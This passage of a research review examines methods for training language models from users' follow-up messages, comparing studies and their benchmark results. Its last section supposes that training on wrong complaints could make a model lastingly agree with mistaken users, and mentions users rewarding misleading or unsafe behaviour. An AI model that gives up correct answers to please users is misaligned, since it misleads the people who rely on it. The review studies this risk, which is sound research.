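| Fresh answer against original | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Complaint-based rewrite against original | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| Complaint-based rewrite against fresh answer | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |

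Both replacements usually beat the original, which is unsurprising because GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models in the logs. The more important result, in the last row, is that using the complaint gave no advantage over starting again, even when the scorer knew what the user had complained about.

The rewrite in that comparison used both the old response and the complaint, so two things changed at once. A weak draft may have made GPT-4o-mini's rewrite worse. A rewrite can also address the second message but answer the first less well, for example by supplying only the missing detail. This would help explain the win rates of 19% and 9% when the scorer saw only the original request.

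Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the replacements. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a harder set of real requests from the same source as WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
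|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers after complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: complaint-based rewrites | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: fresh answers after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
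| WildChat: complaint-based rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaint-based rewrites gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four cases, but the worst WildBench score of the three methods in all four. Simply promoting praised responses and discouraging criticised ones also had mixed results, and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 21.3 with the LMSYS data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that feedback may help only with easy tasks, or that the difference between the benchmarks comes from how much a request leaves unsaid. MT-Bench questions average 92 tokens and WildBench questions average 499. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes might do better on short, vague questions but stray from detailed instructions. The second explanation fits the low scores that complaint-based rewrites received when the scorer could not see the complaint, although neither explanation was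 tested directly.

### Comparing a response with what the model would have said in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's words as written. A language model can often correct itself after reading a complaint, but that improvement normally disappears when the conversation ends. Their method, self-distillation, tries to make it permanent by training the model to respond as it would have if it had already seen the complaint.

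1. Take a conversation history x, the response y and the user's next message o.
2. Add o to the original prompt as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The same model, given this longer prompt, serves as the teacher.
3. Go through the original response one token at a time, and compare the probability of each token with and without o.
4. Make a token more likely if its probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

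The training signal for token i is the log-ratio

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

where π is the model's probability and y_<i is the part of the response before that token. An equivalent description is that training minimises the gap between two sets of predictions,

L = Σ_i KL(π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i))

where KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The predictions made with the complaint in view stay fixed during each update, so only the ordinary predictions move.

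In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.05 after reading the objection. The log-ratio is log(0.05/0.6) ≈ −2.5, so training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its log-ratio is only about 0.05, and training leaves it almost unchanged. The method can therefore discourage the superfluous words without discouraging the correct answer, which a single low score for the whole response could not do.

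This resembles how the pragmatic learner infers the cause of a remark, but it relies on the language model's understanding of the complaint instead of a hand-written model of the speaker. The method can therefore only be as good as that understanding.

### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the log-ratio to what the user wants. They make two assumptions, which they describe as clearly idealised. The first is that users choose their next message according to how much they gain from it:

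p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x)·exp(r(x, y, o))

Here r is the user's hidden reward. The second is that the model revises its answer exactly as Bayes' rule would:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x)·p(o | x, y)

Together these make the log-ratio for a whole response, averaged over the messages the user might send, equal to

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is the term that makes the user's message probabilities add up to 1. On this basis, the researchers say that the method can be interpreted as implicitly maximising the user's reward.

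This interpretation is limited because Z depends on the response. Suppose a user values one response 5 points more than another, whatever message they send next. Both r and log Z are 5 points higher for the preferred response, so the increases cancel and the log-ratio is the same for both responses. Even under the idealised assumptions, the method can only detect preferences that change what the user writes.

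### Benchmark results and simulated users

To test the method on real conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. After removing conversations without a follow-up message, they had 14,000 left, with about 50,000 follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the models in training were evaluating text they had not produced.

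The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to general prompts with a reference model's, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. One ArenaHard column covers mathematics and coding ("hard prompts"), and the other covers creative writing.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
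|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most changes are improvements, but many are small, and the table gives no margins of error. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and also the clearest loss. Its score on hard prompts fell 1.2 points from 9.0, or about 13%, though the researchers call the drop mild. They suggest that smaller models extract a weaker or less stable signal from follow-up messages.

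Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in the logs lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those responses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to an individual. In the first test, Qwen3-8B played a user with a given profile, such as a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing, and commented on summaries by Qwen3-4B. After 50 comments, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 comments, the model soon adapted. In a longer test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

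Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated ones, whose instructions were to use straightforward language, be very brief and comment only on the preferences in their profile. The simulated users had no reason to soften a complaint, change the subject or leave. The same model wrote the comments and judged the results, and the judging instructions excluded factual correctness. The tests show that the method can learn a consistent preference from clear remarks about it, but not how it would handle a hedged remark such as "maybe not ideal".

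### Training on dissatisfaction

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat complaints mainly as a source of bad examples. They used WildFeedback's satisfaction labels, which GPT-4 assigned using rules learned from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 12% of the 88,920 conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction, so a method that needs praised responses has far fewer examples to learn from.

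The model first trains on 491 cases in which a user complained about a response and was satisfied with the revision. Each remaining complaint then provides a pair of responses. The rejected response is the one the user criticised. The current model writes the preferred response after receiving the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve the response. Training raises the probability of the new response relative to the old one, and the cycle can repeat with the updated model.

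One advantage is that the two responses in a pair stay different. If a model writes both, they tend to become more alike as it improves, until there is little left to learn from them. Wang and colleagues prove that their training signal does not vanish in this way, assuming the new response is better than the old one often enough.

They tested the method on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The last row below shows the scores after two rounds of training on all the complaints. AlpacaEval 2 appears twice because its judge tends to give long answers higher scores, and the second version corrects for length.

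| | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Length-corrected, 7B | Length-corrected, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| After DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

The second stage raised each model's WildBench score by about 3 points. The AlpacaEval gains of around 9 points shrink to 3 and 1.3 once corrected for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. Most of the remaining gain was already present after the first 491 pairs.

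The users' own words may have contributed little. When Wang and colleagues generated the preferred responses from the original request without the complaint, the results were only slightly worse. They conclude that the advantage comes from contrasting real failures with fresh responses. The method also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. Trained on that data, the 14B model scored 59.3 on WildBench.

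An even simpler possible explanation is that some of the gain comes from learning to avoid the style of the older GPT models that wrote the rejected responses, whether or not anyone had complained about those responses. None of the main comparisons used randomly chosen responses from the logs as the rejected responses. Liu and colleagues included a random control in their own study, and it did as well as the complaint data or better on WildBench.

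### Training on text critiques that a model wrote

Two methods from 2026 make much fuller use of written feedback, but in both cases another language model wrote the feedback. That model, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters, and the models that learned from its feedback had about 8 billion.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, address a problem that also arises with real users. Feedback is available during training, but people want a good answer on the first try, and a model can learn to correct itself after a critique without getting better at first attempts. One of their two methods trains the model to produce the improved second attempt from the original request. The other also trains the model to predict the critique, so that it learns to recognise its own faults.

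They compared both with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only a score. The figures below are for first attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The first two rows give the share of correct answers, and the third gives a grade from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Score only | Learns from second attempts | Also predicts critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
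| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a single sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. This is consistent with the proofs that rich feedback speeds learning.

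In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the learner write several responses to each request. The learner then receives all of its failed attempts with the critic's comments and writes improved versions. If the original group did badly, one successful revision replaces a failed response in the training data. This gives the learner a successful example for requests where it would otherwise have none.

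Training on 7,500 WildChat requests raised Llama-3.1-8B's WildBench score from −8.3 to 34.4, compared with 25.1 for a method that used critiques of single responses. The advantage was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 48.1 to 68.2, while the best alternative, which used no critiques, reached 67.8.

The requests came from real users, but the researchers did not use what those users said next. A model critic comments on every attempt, tries to identify the error and doesn't change the subject. It may also contain information that the learner lacks, so the learner might be acquiring some of that information as well as learning to use feedback. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it is correcting. These two results are good evidence that models can learn from informative text, but they only weakly support the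 claim that users' messages are informative enough.

### Why studies of overlapping data disagree

Liu and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used conversations from WildChat. Liu and colleagues found that users' complaints made models worse on difficult requests, while the other two groups mostly reported improvements. The studies differ in method, model, benchmark, filtering and baseline.

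Filtering has the most direct evidence. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same method and the same number of conversations, once on the curated WildFeedback selection and once on a random sample of WildChat.

| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
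| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat sample | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

Changing which conversations were used turned a gain on hard prompts into a loss. Liu and colleagues selected complaints with a detector that made many mistakes, so this filtering could explain part of their result, though they did not test this.

The model also matters, since the same data and method helped Qwen3-8B on hard prompts but hurt Qwen3-4B. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' results less well, because GPT-4o-mini had already interpreted the complaints for their small models.

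The methods also teach different things. Imitating a rewrite based on a user's complaint teaches a model to supply, unprompted, what that one user asked for later. WildBench's graders see only the request, so they may mark down such additions. DRIFT's preferred responses also take the complaint into account, but the model learns something less specific: to prefer its own style of answer to an old, criticised one.

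Benchmark scores are hard to compare across the studies because Liu and colleagues graded WildBench answers with MT-Bench's instructions, while Wang and colleagues used WildBench's own task score. More importantly, Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether a model improved on its starting point and on other self-training methods. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model succeeded by the first standard, since complaint-based rewrites raised its score from −19.0 to 41.5 or 31.8. It looks like a failure only when compared with the fresh answers from GPT-4o-mini, which did better still.

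I therefore think these papers disagree less than the headlines suggest. Liu and colleagues found that the content of complaints added nothing on hard requests, and Wang and colleagues found that removing the complaint from the prompt made little difference. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the content most. Replacing users' messages with a generic complaint would show whether the words themselves help, but their benchmark tests did not include this comparison, which Song and colleagues made with critiques.

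All three groups also measured success with benchmarks, several of them graded by another language model. None of the groups asked the people who had complained whether the trained model worked better for them.

### Users who leave without a word

A log contains only what users chose to write. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, about 6,000 consisted of one request and one response. Some of those users presumably got what they needed and others gave up, but the logs don't show which. Asking for ratings does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and say that these users often have extreme opinions.

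*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty for actions such as copying an answer. People copy answers they like when looking up facts, but rarely copy anything in open-ended conversation, even when they are satisfied. A learner that treated every uncopied response as bad would therefore mostly learn which topics people copy from. The paper argues that existing corrections are inadequate because some assume unbiased data and others need explicit labels.

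Researchers can also collect signals that do not depend on writing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), 59 paid participants let researchers record their mouse movements and, through a webcam, where they were looking. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, many users would object to an assistant that watched their eyes, and the signals show that something held a reader's attention but not why.

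Even users who reply have seen only one response. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would react to a draft before sending it. The researchers train on the user's real reply to the draft they saw and on a simulated user's replies to the drafts the assistant discarded, so it is again uncertain whether the simulated replies resemble what real users would write.

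### When the next message is a new request

A follow-up can also be unrelated to the quality of the last response. Someone who receives a plot and then asks for a summary of the data may be happy with the plot. A complaint may also be about an earlier response, a possibility that Liu and colleagues acknowledge they ignored.

The simplest approach is to tell a language model to ignore such messages. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) prompts the model to write rules based only on feedback about the original request, and lets it return an empty list if the user has moved on. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to a person using their past conversations, assumes only that responses get better on average after messages that contain feedback. It accepts that in any one conversation the user may be advancing the task or may have changed their mind. The method still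 depends on identifying which messages contain feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that self-distillation largely solves the problem by itself. In one of their examples, a user requests an email and then asks, "What is 27*4?" Knowing this question hardly changes how the model would write the email, so the log-ratios are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. The examples are convincing but few, and the follow-ups are on very different topics from the original requests. A request to make the email longer would be a harder case, because the user could be complaining about the email or could have changed their mind about what they want.

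Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, object that a single message often contains several parts with different scopes. Their system separates these parts and compares each with the original request.

- Fix: every fully satisfactory response to the request would have this property.
- Spec: some satisfactory responses have it and others do not.
- Null: the part is unclear, unrelated, in conflict with the request or a new request.

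In one illustration, correcting a factual error and keeping to a length limit are Fixes, an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and a request for a poem is Null. The system builds Fixes into the model's default behaviour. A second component handles Specs by deciding, for each new response, whether an optional refinement applies and is still missing. Null parts lead to no change.

This directly answers how far a lesson should generalise, which cannot be determined from a log of one conversation. The answer depends heavily on judgement. For example, labelling the y-axis is a Fix if every acceptable plot has labels, and a Spec if a quick sketch would have been enough. An unmodified copy of the model being trained makes that decision, so if it misunderstands what the task required, the trained model can learn the wrong default for all users.

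### Complaints that are wrong

Users also complain about correct answers. Suppose someone asks for 7 × 8, the assistant replies "56", and the user writes, "No, it's 54." If this message lowers the probability the model assigns to "56", the log-ratio is negative, and self-distillation makes the correct answer less likely in later conversations. If the message barely changes that probability, training on it would have little effect. Training could therefore turn a model's tendency to accept mistaken corrections within a conversation into a lasting tendency to agree with mistaken users.

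Silent users make this worse because most people who accept the answer 56 have no reason to write back, so objections to it are overrepresented in the log. The feedback is biased in the sense used in the proofs, and collecting more of it would not help.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward misleading or unsafe behaviour over repeated conversations, and that their method alone cannot distinguish harmless signals from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt, which could specify when the model should follow or disregard a complaint. Li and colleagues' system gives no weight to parts of a message that conflict with the task, but it too relies on the model to recognise the conflict.

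The available checks cover related problems, not what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT did not make models easier to jailbreak or more toxic. Kleine Buening and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (0.366 before training and 0.365 after). Researchers could test the effect of such disputes by adding false corrections to the training conversations and measuring how often the trained model repeats the errors to users who never made them.
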